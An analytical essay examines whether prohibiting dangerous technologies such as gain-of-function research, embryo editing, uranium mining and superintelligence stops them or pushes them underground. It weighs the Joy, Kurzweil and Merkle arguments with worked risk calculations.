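# Whether banning a dangerous technology stops it or drives it underground

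## What it means to prohibit a technology, and what can happen next

A ban can make it illegal to research, manufacture, possess or use a technology. Governments have banned weapons, medical procedures, kinds of laboratory work and the mining of particular ores, usually because they judged them too dangerous to allow. People have long disagreed about whether such bans work. Supporters expect a ban to stop or at least delay the dangerous work, while critics expect the work to continue in secret, where nobody can make it safer. Some critics point to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In 2025 and 2026 the dispute returned over proposals to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

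In May 2023, Florida outlawed research that is reasonably likely to create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", roughly a germ that someone has made more contagious or deadly and that could spread out of control. The Florida Governor's Office (2023) used the more familiar name, "gain of function" research, in *Permanent Protections for Floridians from the “Biomedical Security State”*. A virologist in Tampa who wanted the results of such research could drop the project or switch to germs found in nature, which *Enhanced potential pandemic pathogen research prohibited* (Florida Statutes, 2023) excludes from the definition. She could also move to a state without such a law, because Florida's covers only research "in this state". Or she could continue in secret, although anyone applying for state or local research money must now disclose whether the work falls under the ban.

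Her choice decides what the law achieves, and the text of the law does not settle it.

### What a ban covers and whom it binds

Some bans apply at a much earlier stage than others. Florida's ban applies to research. Sweden's parliament banned a form of production, uranium mining, in 2018. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extends to possession, since the countries that join it agree not to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. The Hague Convention of 1899 dealt only with use. It barred armies from using poison gas, bombs dropped from balloons and expanding bullets in war (Trager, 2022, *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*). Limits on the peacetime spread of a technology became a widely shared aim only after 1945.

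To judge whether a ban works, one has to know which stage of a technology it covers. One example is the editing of genes in human embryos, which changes the DNA of the resulting child and of that child's descendants. Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford, told KTVU for *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* that no federal statute makes it illegal to edit an embryo in a laboratory. A few states, such as North and South Dakota, have strict laws against research on embryos, but most do not. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gains jurisdiction when someone wants to put the edited embryo into a woman. Embryo editing in American laboratories is therefore not evidence that scientists are flouting the federal ban, which doesn't cover that work. The worldwide moratorium on gene-edited children that scientists called for in 2019 had a similar scope. According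 to The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, the proposal covered implanting edited embryos but not laboratory research.

Bans also differ in whom they bind. Members of a profession can agree to bind themselves, as in December 2015, when the organisers of an international summit on gene editing declared unanimously that it would be "irresponsible" to create genetically modified children without knowing that the method was safe. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had created such children. MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) said of the 2015 statement, "A fat lot of good that did." Some of the statement's signatories then called for the global moratorium, which governments would have to keep.

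National law binds firms, as Sweden's law bound mining companies, and can send people to prison, but it mostly applies only within the country's borders. A treaty such as the Biological Weapons Convention binds the states that join it, which must then control their own laboratories and officials.

### Five kinds of rule, applied to a uranium mine

People use several terms for these rules, often loosely. Uranium mines illustrate the differences, because governments have treated them in nearly every possible way.

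A prohibition makes developing, making or holding a technology illegal for everyone it binds. Even a careful operator cannot get a licence for the banned activity. Sweden had such a rule for uranium. According to World Nuclear News' *Legislative proposals to lift Sweden's uranium mining ban*, parliament banned both exploration and mining in May 2018, and the authorities issued no permits for applications submitted from 1 August that year.

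A moratorium is a ban meant to end at a set date or when stated conditions are met, but the label on a ban is a poor guide to how long it will last. Virginia has had a moratorium on uranium mining since 1982, according to the National Academies' *Uranium Mining in Virginia*. Under the Code of Virginia's *Uranium mining permit applications*, no state agency may accept an application to mine uranium until the legislature has created a permitting programme by statute. That provision was still in the code in July 2026. Sweden's prohibition, which had no end date, lasted less than eight years.

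Relinquishment goes further than either. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, used the word for giving up a whole line of research because its results are too dangerous. Joy (2000) wanted to limit "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". For uranium, that would mean closing the mine and also giving up the search for new deposits and better ways to extract the metal.

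Oversight lets the activity go on under licence, inspection, audit or public ownership. Sweden moved to this kind of rule for uranium mining on 1 January 2026, when uranium became a "concession mineral", a class for minerals especially useful to society, according to the Riksdag's *Uranium mining to be allowed in Sweden*. Oversight can be strict or light. Later in 2026, the Swedish parliament stopped regulating uranium mines as nuclear facilities, and mining companies no longer needed the municipality's explicit consent, according to World Nuclear News' *Sweden's Parliament approves reclassification of uranium mining*. In eight years, Sweden went from banning uranium mining to licensing it, and then to licensing it on easier terms.

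Supervised development is the strongest form of oversight. A public or international body does the dangerous work itself, and nobody else may. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a 1946 American plan for controlling atomic energy, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would do all the world's uranium mining. Mining by anyone else would be illegal, whatever its purpose, so the plan included a prohibition that applied to everyone except one agency. Joy counted the plan as a form of relinquishment because nations would have handed over their weapons work. But the Authority would have kept studying atomic explosives, so the plan would not have ended that line of research.

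The mine also shows why verification, or checking that other parties are keeping to a rule, is easier under some rules than others. Uranium is dual use, meaning the same ore can end up in a power station or a bomb. If nations may mine it for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to work out where the ore is going. They do this through nuclear safeguards, a system of accounting, inspection and monitoring meant to detect in time that permitted work is being turned to weapons. Inspectors only have to find a mine if all national mining is illegal. Joy made the general point that the harder it is to tell a forbidden activity from a legitimate one, the harder verification becomes. The AI proposals raise the same problem over compute, the processing power used to train or run an AI system, because harmless and dangerous systems can run on the same chips.

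### Four results of a ban

Once a ban is in force, the work can stop, slow down, move abroad openly, or continue in secret. Displacement is the open movement of work to a place where the ban does not apply. Underground development is work that its organisers hide from the authority that banned it. The difference matters to a regulator, who can watch a displaced project, argue with its host government and perhaps persuade that government to pass the same law, but can do none of this about a project nobody has told them about or detected. Commentators sometimes blur the two by saying that "the work just goes elsewhere".

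A single ban can have several of these results at once because people respond to it differently. Bans on gene-edited babies are a good example. Seventy countries prohibit making them, according to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026). In the United States, a long-standing act of Congress bars the FDA from considering such experiments.

Cathy Tie, who runs Origin Genomics, a New York company, has stayed within that law. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (NPR, 2026) describes how her scientists take stem cells from donated embryos and test which gene editors might correct inherited defects. She hopes the data will persuade Congress to lift the ban. Her work continues, but the ban has slowed it by ruling out a pregnancy and making part of her task political.

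The reporter Katherine Long told KQED that Preventive, a company in San Francisco, was exploring other jurisdictions for its research, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. If the company moves, that will be a case of displacement. R. Alta Charo, an emerita professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism", with patients travelling to wherever the rules are loosest. Seventy countries have laws on embryo editing, but well over a hundred do not.

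He Jiankui secretly edited human embryos to make the children resistant to HIV, and the world learned of it in 2018, after two girls had been born. He received a three-year prison sentence the following year. The secret came out because he announced it himself. A scientist who wanted the result but not the fame might have kept quiet for much longer.

Of the four outcomes, work that stops is the hardest to document. There may be fertility doctors who thought about editing embryos, looked up the law and did something else, but journalists have no reason to write about them. A perfectly hidden project leaves no public trace either. The known cases are therefore displaced work and secrets that leaked. A list of them can make a ban look less effective than it was, because it omits the people who were deterred, or more effective, because it omits those who were never caught.

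### Why a broken ban is not necessarily a failed one

A ban has been broken if somebody did what it forbids, but that doesn't prove the ban failed, although people often offer it as proof. A ban has failed if it left the world no better off than it would have been without it.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it on a large scale. Trager nevertheless argues that such agreements matter "even when they are violated". Writing in 2022, he noted that only one state, Syria, had recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and that scientists could not admit to working on them. He thinks the convention probably reduced the role of these weapons in world affairs.

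Some invented numbers make the logic plainer. Suppose ten laboratories work openly on a dangerous germ, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious leak in any year. That gives an expected 0.1 leaks a year. A ban closes eight of the laboratories and two go into hiding, so the ban has certainly been broken. If the hidden laboratories are as careful as they were before, the expected number of leaks falls to 0.02. For the ban to make matters worse, each hidden laboratory would have to be more than five times as likely to leak as an open one. More generally, if a share s of the work survives underground, the ban backfires on this measure only when hidden work is more than 1/s times as dangerous as open work. With half the work surviving, hidden laboratories need only be twice as bad. (The sum leaves out any good the closed laboratories would have done, which also belongs in the account.)

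A ban can also fail without anyone violating it. If every laboratory covered by Florida's law moved to another state and continued its work, none would have broken the law, but the danger to the world would be the same. A ban would also have no effect if nobody wanted to do what it prohibited, even though everyone would comply.

Both claims about success therefore depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the ban, and such estimates are shaky. Trager concedes that nobody can know with much certainty which biological weapons states would have built and used without the convention. He thinks they would have used more, given how willing some leaders are to shock and intimidate. That is a reasonable guess, but he also observes that the convention was easier to agree because some powerful countries thought germ weapons were less effective than their other weapons. Those countries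 might have built few germ weapons anyway, in which case the convention deserves less of the credit.

Embryo editing has the same difficulty. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who spent years on such research, told Undark for *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* that he had seen no sign of anyone pushing it towards the clinic until 2025, when several companies appeared at once. The American ban was in place both before and after they appeared, so it cannot explain the change. But the tools had improved. The standard method, CRISPR-Cas9, cuts both strands of the DNA and can cause large unintended changes in an embryo, possibly even the loss of a whole chromosome, whereas the newer base editing changes one letter at a time, as Hunt explains. Some of the earlier restraint was probably due to the technology not working well enough to tempt anybody, so the ban is better tested now that embryo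 editing is more worth pursuing.

The answer also depends on what the ban is compared with. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepts that any system of safeguards carries some risk of illicit operations, and compares that risk with making no attempt at international control. A ban that some people evade can look very good next to no control, but it might look poor next to a well-run licensing system. Oversight has to be compared with its alternatives too. Trager notes that critics of the nuclear non-proliferation regime think its offer of peaceful technology led some states to develop weapons they otherwise would not have.

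### The three positions

One camp holds that bans backfire because they remove the open, careful researchers and leave the work to people willing to hide it. A second camp, which includes Joy, holds that bans can work because they can stop or slow enough of the dangerous activity to be worthwhile, even if some people cheat. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that the technologies Joy feared were inevitable, and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment. A third camp takes the 1946 plan as its model and holds that a public body should do the dangerous work and bar everyone else from it.

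## The argument that bans drive development underground

The best-known version of the argument that bans backfire dates from 2000. That April, *Wired* published Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*, which warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (manipulating matter at the scale of single atoms) could endanger the human species. Within months, several technologists replied that giving up this research would increase the danger.

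Kurzweil, an inventor, shared most of Joy's fears and often defended him against people who thought the dangers were fantasy, but he disagreed with him about the remedy. Kurzweil wrote that giving up broad areas of technology would "only push these technologies underground where development would continue unimpeded by ethics or regulation". Terrorists and other irresponsible people, he argued, would then have "a monopoly on deadly expertise".

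The philosopher Max More had already attacked Joy's proposal in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He put the chances of worldwide relinquishment at "practically zero". He thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because it would mean "disarming the responsible" and leaving the technology to people full of hatred and ambition.

Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, took this argument furthest in a June 2000 interview. In a passage that Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* reprints, he said that relinquishment, "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all". He argued that if it is 99.99 percent effective, the 0.01 percent who ignore it will be the ones who develop the technology.

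Similar arguments are now common in the debate over AI. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), Thierer called bans and pauses "largely futile because most nations will not agree to them", and doubted that rogue states or terrorists would comply. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) replied that research would move to China, and that criminals and terrorists might build black-market versions in "underground labs".

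Daniel Castro argues in ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) that a ban would halt scientific progress, weaken the American economy and national security, and leave the country behind others that embrace new tools. These harms could occur even if nobody hid their work. He prefers incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*, which discusses Castro's article, mentions the fear that a ban would "drive research underground", but attributes it to unnamed "proponents".

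The argument that bans drive development underground concerns people who are bound by a ban and carry on secretly. It is easy to confuse with two other objections that often appear alongside it. If most nations refuse to sign a ban, as Thierer predicts, their laboratories have no reason to hide their work. If researchers leave for a country with looser rules, which Thierer calls "innovation arbitrage", the ban has displaced their work rather than driven it underground.

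Some people who make this argument would also oppose a ban that worked. Max More wrote that even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds of survival, it would not necessarily be the most ethical choice. The Mindplex article calls creating superintelligent "mind children" a cosmic duty. Evidence about hidden laboratories is unlikely to change either view, but it matters a great deal to anyone who would accept a ban if it made people safer.

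### The argument in five steps

Put together from its various authors, the argument runs as follows:

1. People still want the technology after the ban.
2. The ban mainly stops people who obey the law.
3. Some of the others continue in secret.
4. Secret work is less safe than open work.
5. The responsible people who stopped would have built defences, and now nobody builds them.

The conclusion is that the ban has made the world more dangerous. Each step is plausible for some technologies, but some steps support the conclusion much more than others.

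### Who would carry on

Demand often outlasts a ban. Kurzweil expected the new technologies to cure diseases and make a lot of money, and he thought it would be "economic suicide" for any person, company or country to give them up. Mindplex cites the billions that technology companies are spending on AI and military interest in it.

But a ban reduces demand as well as supply. A company that makes an illegal product in secret can't advertise it or show it to ordinary investors, so it loses much of its commercial reason to make it. Someone who wants a weapon loses much less. Kurzweil was therefore probably right to worry about who would keep developing a banned technology, but the profits he described are a weaker reason to expect the work to continue.

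He also thought nanotechnology was inevitable, because it was the end point of a long trend towards smaller machines and many separate projects were pursuing it. Michael Dertouzos, of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, objected to this kind of claim in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, his exchange with Kurzweil. He wrote that people are bad at judging where technologies are headed, and that futurists should not present wild ideas to the public as inevitable or even likely. Kurzweil reported there a consensus among nanotechnologists that self-replicating machines would be feasible in the 2020s, if not sooner. Nobody has banned these machines, and in late 2026 they are still hypothetical. A technology can fail to arrive for reasons unrelated to the law, in which case a ban has no development to drive underground.

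The next step in the argument is that bans stop only the law-abiding, but a ban with penalties also stops some reckless people. A biologist with no respect for a ban may still fear prison, need a grant, or depend on a technician who would report her. Max More replied to Joy that six billion people would never agree to give up such useful technologies. That is a good objection to a scheme that needs everyone's consent, but governments can outlaw an activity without the consent of the people who want to do it.

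He knew that Joy's supporters might turn to coercion, and said coercion would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". Kurzweil (2004), in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, agreed that nobody could stop these technologies without a totalitarian system. Thierer argues more specifically that because the same basic science serves good and bad uses, the authorities would have to watch scientists continuously, which would itself discourage useful research.

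This is a serious objection to strict enforcement, but those who raise it concede that enough policing could stop the work. They can still dispute how much policing a given technology requires and whether the loss of liberty is worth it. The alternatives to a ban need policing too, because anyone willing to break a ban would also ignore a licensing rule. Kurzweil's own programme of oversight included computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement.

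The argument also assumes that people who defy a ban can complete the work in secret. This is most plausible for work that fits in a small laboratory, such as engineering germs, which Kurzweil expected any college biology department to be able to do. It is less plausible for work that needs a large industrial plant. Even Max More, who considered the spread of nuclear weapons a failure of control, noted that nuclear technology is relatively easy to detect. Thierer observes that nobody can say how much of the success in containing nuclear and chemical weapons is due to treaties and how much to the expense of making the weapons.

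Thierer thinks AI lacks this constraint because software has no physical form. Andrea Miotti replies in Persuasion that the data centres behind powerful AI use as much electricity as small cities and that satellites can track them, though better algorithms and chips may make this monitoring impossible within a few years.

How well a programme can be hidden also depends on who runs it. Thierer's example of a successful secret is the Soviet germ weapons programme, which a superpower ran on its own closed territory (whether the treaty it violated helped cause it is a separate question). A terrorist group has no such territory and far fewer scientists. The argument becomes misleading when people assume that a group with a terrorist's motives would also have the Soviet Union's ability to hide a programme.

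### Whether hidden work is more dangerous

Hidden work could become more dangerous for two reasons. The people who continue after a ban may be more reckless than those who stopped, and having to hide may also make them work less safely.

Secrecy could make the work more dangerous. A secret laboratory can't invite an inspector, publish an account of a near miss or call in outside experts after an accident without revealing itself. But it does have a strong reason to be careful, because an accident may lead the authorities to it. The difference in safety between open and secret work also depends on how well the government supervises open laboratories. If they face hardly any safety rules, a laboratory that goes underground loses little protection. Most of the historical evidence on the size of this difference comes from secret state weapons programmes.

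A ban that stops only the more careful developers can still reduce the overall danger. Suppose nineteen careful projects each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and one reckless project has a 10 percent chance. A ban closes the nineteen, but the reckless one continues. The average risk per project rises from 1.45 percent to 10 percent, which is the kind of change that alarms Merkle. But the chance of a disaster somewhere falls from about 26 percent to 10 percent, because the ban removes the risk from the careful projects without making the reckless one more dangerous.

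So when responsible people leave, the total risk can rise only if they were limiting the danger from everyone else, which the last step addresses.

### The loss of defences

Kurzweil stated this step most clearly in 2004. He wrote that people who call for relinquishment imagine future dangers let loose on today's unprepared world, when defences would have improved along with the dangers. His example was "gray goo", nanobots that replicate without restraint. By the time anyone could make it, he expected "blue goo", police nanobots that fight the bad ones, to exist too. He thought the surest way to prevent such defences was to give up the pursuit of knowledge in broad areas.

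Kurzweil's argument depends on this step more than on the others, as his support for some narrow bans shows. He endorsed the Foresight Institute's proposed guideline that nanotechnologists give up making things that can replicate in a natural environment. He also favoured a ban on replicating machines that carry their own copying instructions. In a design by Merkle, replicating machines would instead have to fetch their instructions from a secure central server. Max More pointed out that less cautious developers would refuse even these limits. If a few outlaws were enough to make a ban self-defeating, Kurzweil's narrow bans would be self-defeating too. He could support them consistently because they leave responsible researchers nearly all of the field, including the knowledge needed for defence.

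Kurzweil's evidence was the computer virus. He argued that programmers have largely contained viruses because the necessary knowledge is widely available, and that restricting it would have slowed every response. In 2000 he put the damage at much less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit people got from computers and networks. The example is reasonable but limited. It shows that an open field can defend itself, but it can't show what would have happened under a ban, because there wasn't one. Infections also rarely killed anybody, so programmers could learn from one how to stop the next. Kurzweil saw this difficulty and replied that people would respond to a lethal threat with far more intensity. They surely would, but they might still be too late. He called the contest between threats and defenses a race and admitted that each protection works only up to a certain level of sophistication.

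The claim that a ban weakens defence is strongest where defence requires the same tool as the attack. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* gives the example of AI that could design a deadly virus but also help develop a vaccine quickly, perhaps even a universal one. A ban on the AI would give up both uses. Thierer cites a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which called it "an invitation to disaster" to face AI-equipped adversaries without AI. The claim is weaker where older tools are enough for defence, or where the ban exempts defensive work.

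The argument also assumes that responsible developers can make the technology safe. Mindplex proposes that "good" superintelligence should find and neutralise the bad kind. But the people who signed the Future of Life Institute's statement want to wait because they don't think there is yet a scientific consensus that anyone can build superintelligence safely. If they are right, the responsible projects are also a source of the danger, and closing them could weaken the world's defences very little. Germ research has a milder version of the same problem, since even a careful vaccine laboratory can have a leak.

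### Twenty open projects and a few hidden ones

A worked example shows how much difference the loss of defences makes. The previous section's example used the expected number of leaks, but if a single disaster would be ruinous, the probability of at least one is a more useful measure.

If twenty open projects each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that all twenty avoid one is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 percent. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore about 18 percent.

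Suppose twenty open projects each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, which gives a combined chance of about 18 percent. If a ban closes nineteen of them and one continues in secret, the ban raises the risk only if the secret project's chance of causing a disaster is more than about 18 percent, or 18 times that of an open project. If three continue in secret, the threshold is about 6.5 percent each. In general, if k projects continue in secret, the ban raises the risk when each one's chance of disaster is greater than 1 − 0.99^(20/k).

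The sum assumes that the projects are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more likely. This assumption favours the ban. If all twenty projects used the same design with the same possible flaw, they would succeed or fail together, and the overall risk would be only 1 percent. A single hidden project with a 2 percent chance of disaster would then make the ban harmful.

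The sum also leaves out timing, which may favour a ban. A hidden project could take ten years longer than an open one, and supporters of bans value that delay highly. Finally, the sum leaves out any effect that closing the open projects might have on anyone's defences.

Kurzweil would reject that last assumption. Suppose the open projects also produce defences that stop nine disasters out of ten, and the 1 percent is the risk that remains afterwards. If a ban ends that defensive work, each hidden project's risk rises to 10 percent, even if its staff are as careful as before. The table compares the results with the world's 18 percent risk without a ban.

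| Projects that continue in secret | Risk each must exceed for the ban to backfire | Overall risk if defences survive | Overall risk if defences are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 2% | 19% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 3% | 27% |

The ban still helps if one project continues in secret. It does slight harm if two do and substantial harm if three do, even though in that last case it has closed seventeen of the twenty projects and nobody has become more careless.

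The result depends on how good the defences would have been. If they stopped only half of all disasters, losing them would double each hidden project's risk to 2 percent, and ten of the twenty projects would have to continue in secret before the ban did any harm. Opponents who argue that outlaws would ignore a ban therefore also need to say which defences it would prevent and how well they would work.

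### What Merkle's claim leaves out

The same test can be applied to Merkle's figures. Suppose 10,000 groups are working on a technology, one of them would ignore a ban, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. Together they carry a risk of about 1 percent. For the ban to raise the risk, the group that ignores it would have to be about 10,000 times as dangerous as an ordinary one. If each group's chance were one in 10,000, the combined risk would be 63 percent, and the remaining group's own chance of causing a disaster would have to be higher than that.

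Imperfect enforcement shows only that some risk remains. Merkle can't infer from it that a group that dangerous exists, although such a group is conceivable, perhaps one that is trying to cause the disaster.

Merkle might answer that he was asking who ends up with the technology, not thinking about accidents. If a single irresponsible group ends up with it, it hardly matters how many other groups gave up. This is a fairer reading of his words, but it assumes that the surviving group can finish without the rest of the field, and about as soon as the field would have. Otherwise the ban has prevented or delayed the technology, and Merkle was wrong to call it "not effective at all".

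Even then, the ban has only failed to help. To show that it did harm, Merkle must also show either that hiding made the group so much more dangerous that the added risk outweighs all the risk from the projects that closed, or that responsible developers, left alone, would have been able to protect everyone against this group. The second argument, which is Kurzweil's point about defences, is more promising because it can hold even when the hidden group is no more reckless than it was before.

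Whether these premises hold depends mostly on the technology. Merkle is right to fear a nearly perfect ban if the one group in 10,000 that ignores it can engineer a plague in a rented laboratory, and only the scientists who obeyed the ban could have developed a cure. But a ban that stops 99.99 percent of groups works as well as a perfect one if the remaining group can't finish without the others' staff, suppliers and published results.

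## The argument that prohibition can work

Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous parts of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products might copy themselves. An engineered germ or a self-replicating machine could multiply after a single release, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also expected that small groups would be able to do such work without rare materials or large plants.

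He never listed the experiments that should stop. He hoped people would first agree on what future they wanted and then decide what to give up. Since Kurzweil accepted some narrow bans, it is hard to tell how much the two men would have disagreed about a specific list.

Joy answered the claim that a ban would deprive the world of defences. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, built from nanomachines that would attack dangerous replicators. Joy objected that nothing could prevent this shield from attacking the biosphere itself. He expected defences against all three technologies to come too late and to be at least as dangerous as the threats. If he was right, the world would lose very little by closing the responsible laboratories. But he gave little support for this expectation, and vaccines are a counterexample.

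Joy's model for relinquishment was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, alone and without preconditions. He explained the decision by self-interest. The weapons took enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them, so the Americans would have been doing their enemies' research for them. The same reasoning gives a country a reason to stop developing anything that is hard to invent and easy to copy, even when its rivals continue.

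Joy called verification "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one". He thought nuclear weapons had been easier to verify, because military and commercial work were fairly easy to separate and instruments could detect radioactivity from bomb tests. Companies were developing his three technologies for sale, so inspectors would need access to commercial laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale. He admitted that people would resist the loss of privacy, and he wanted new protections for the trade secrets inspectors would see. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations, even at high personal cost.

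### The technologies nobody remembers

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people appear to have slowed drastically over worries about safety or ethics. Grace was responding to a common reply to Joy, that nobody has ever stopped a useful technology. One technology on the list is a vaccine against strep A bacteria. The FDA banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year.

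Grace drew partly on a spreadsheet by Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher who has collected dozens of cases of technological restraint. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. States have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

History books cover weapons that were built but mostly leave out abandoned ones, such as Teller's giant bomb, which few people have heard of. Suppose governments consider twenty dangerous technologies, build ten and drop ten. If people later remember nine of the ten that were built and one of the ten that were dropped, then 90 percent of the cases they can name went ahead. They will conclude that stopping a technology is almost impossible, even though governments stopped half of them.

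People also tend to discount the abandoned technologies they do know about. If a government gives up a weapon out of fear of it, observers may later assume that the weapon would never have worked.

Many projects ended because they cost too much or lost a bureaucratic fight, and these provide little evidence of what a ban can do. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* therefore looks only for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly have fallen on others.

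Even this test is hard to apply. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) reviews three cases: geoengineering (altering the climate to reduce global warming), nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Society stood to gain hundreds of billions of dollars or more, but it isn't clear that any one company or government could have collected much of it. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that anyone resisted a strong temptation. Most of the restraint also came from regulation, cost or professional opinion rather than an outright ban. So the record shows that people sometimes stop a valuable technology, but it isn't enough to estimate how often prohibition works.

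### What delay is worth

Grace quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's careful version of the idea that a technology will arrive in the end. He conjectures that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture doesn't specify when, so a person can accept it and still care a great deal whether a capability arrives in five years or fifty.

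Suppose that each year there is a 10 percent chance that somebody builds the technology, if nobody has yet, and that a ban cuts this to 2 percent. The chance that it is still unbuilt after 20 years rises from about 12 percent (0.9^20) to about 67 percent (0.98^20), and the average wait rises from 10 years to 50. The technology would probably still be built eventually, since the chance that somebody has built it after a century under the ban is about 87 percent. By Merkle's rule that anything short of perfect relinquishment is useless, those extra decades would count for nothing.

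The example assumes that the yearly chance stays at 2 percent, which may make the ban look more effective than it would be. If chips and tools keep improving, breaking the ban gets easier. If the chance started at 2 percent and rose by one percentage point a year, only about 8 percent of such bans would hold for 20 years. That is a worse result than a steady 10 percent yearly chance with no ban would give, although the chance without a ban would presumably rise too.

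Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want to ban work on superintelligence. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the book's website, they suggest that people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a consumer laptop in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving. They would restrict those improvements as well, and they argue that a ban is less intrusive now, while the work still needs huge numbers of specialised chips. To delay a dangerous technology for long, a ban may therefore have to cover far more than the technology itself.

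A ban that only delays a disaster gives people some more years of life, which is worth having but falls well short of what supporters of bans hope for. To achieve more, people must use the delay to make the technology safer, build defences or negotiate an agreement. Grace points out that a year contains eight billion person-years, so only a tiny fraction need go to useful work. Political relations and public opinion can also change in that time, and she recalls how fast people changed their minds about covid in February 2020.

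A ban may forbid the research it was meant to make time for, and people disagree about what work would be useful. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith wants researchers to spend the time on alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, an AI company, but writes for himself.) He thinks they need real AI systems to study, and eventually AI systems to help with the research. If he is right, a ban on all advanced AI work would waste much of the time it gains. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather invest in raising the intelligence of adult humans, who might then solve the problem. If they are right, the exemption Carlsmith wants for alignment research could produce the dangerous system.

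Delay also has disadvantages. In 2026 Bostrom argued that if safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen human lives, people alive today should accept a delay of perhaps a few years at most, because some of them die every year while they wait. Carlsmith puts that background death rate at about 0.75 percent a year. For civilisation as a whole, he uses a 0.1 percent yearly risk of some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count.

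His two rates give very different answers when applied to the 40 years that the ban in the example adds on average. Suppose the technology would carry a 20 percent risk of killing everyone if it came now, and would remove the background dangers if it went well. At 0.1 percent a year, civilisation runs about a 4 percent risk of another catastrophe during the wait, so the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the technology's risk from 20 percent to below about 17 percent. At 0.75 percent a year, 26 percent of people now alive die while waiting. If only people now alive count, no safety research could make up for those deaths, because even a perfectly safe technology would reach only 74 percent of them, compared with 80 percent without the delay. Carlsmith gives future generations a large weight, and guesses that at least a few years of delay would be worth it, possibly many more.

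### Fewer people, with less to work with

Supporters of bans can explain the drop from 10 percent to 2 in the example by what an outlawed field loses besides its investors. Students who want a career go elsewhere. Scientists who stay can't publish, so they earn no credit and nobody corrects their errors. Each hidden group has to repeat mistakes that another has already made.

Nuclear power is the nearest thing to evidence that prohibition can work, although the United States regulated it rather than banning it. Korzekwa reports that plants at first became cheaper as new technologies usually do, with costs falling by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition made plants more expensive and reduced the number of new ones. Engineers had fewer chances to learn from building them, and the technology stopped getting cheaper. He estimates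 that safety oversight raised American construction costs tenfold.

Obstacles much smaller than a ban can hold up valuable work. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but according to Grace, nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. No law prevented anyone from trying sooner, and bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

But a government that breaks a ban can replace most of what the ban takes away by paying salaries, building laboratories and giving its scientists secret journals and medals. The argument from lost resources therefore applies much more strongly to companies and private groups than to states. It is also weak for some of the work that frightened Joy most. If knowledge alone is enough to make a plague, as he believed, a group can use everything published openly before the ban and needs little investment.

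Yudkowsky, who supports a ban, argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would delay superintelligence by less than 5 percent, because adding researchers doesn't speed up discovery in proportion. He therefore thinks a ban must apply everywhere.

His point weakens the case for small cuts much more than the case for large ones. Suppose the speed of research rises with the square root of the number of researchers. Removing 5 percent of them would slow the work by only about 2.5 percent, but removing 99 percent would make it ten times slower. Removing Merkle's 99.99 percent would make it a hundred times slower, so a project that would have taken ten years without a ban would take the remaining researchers a thousand. The square root is only an illustration, and a brilliant or well-funded group would do better than it suggests.

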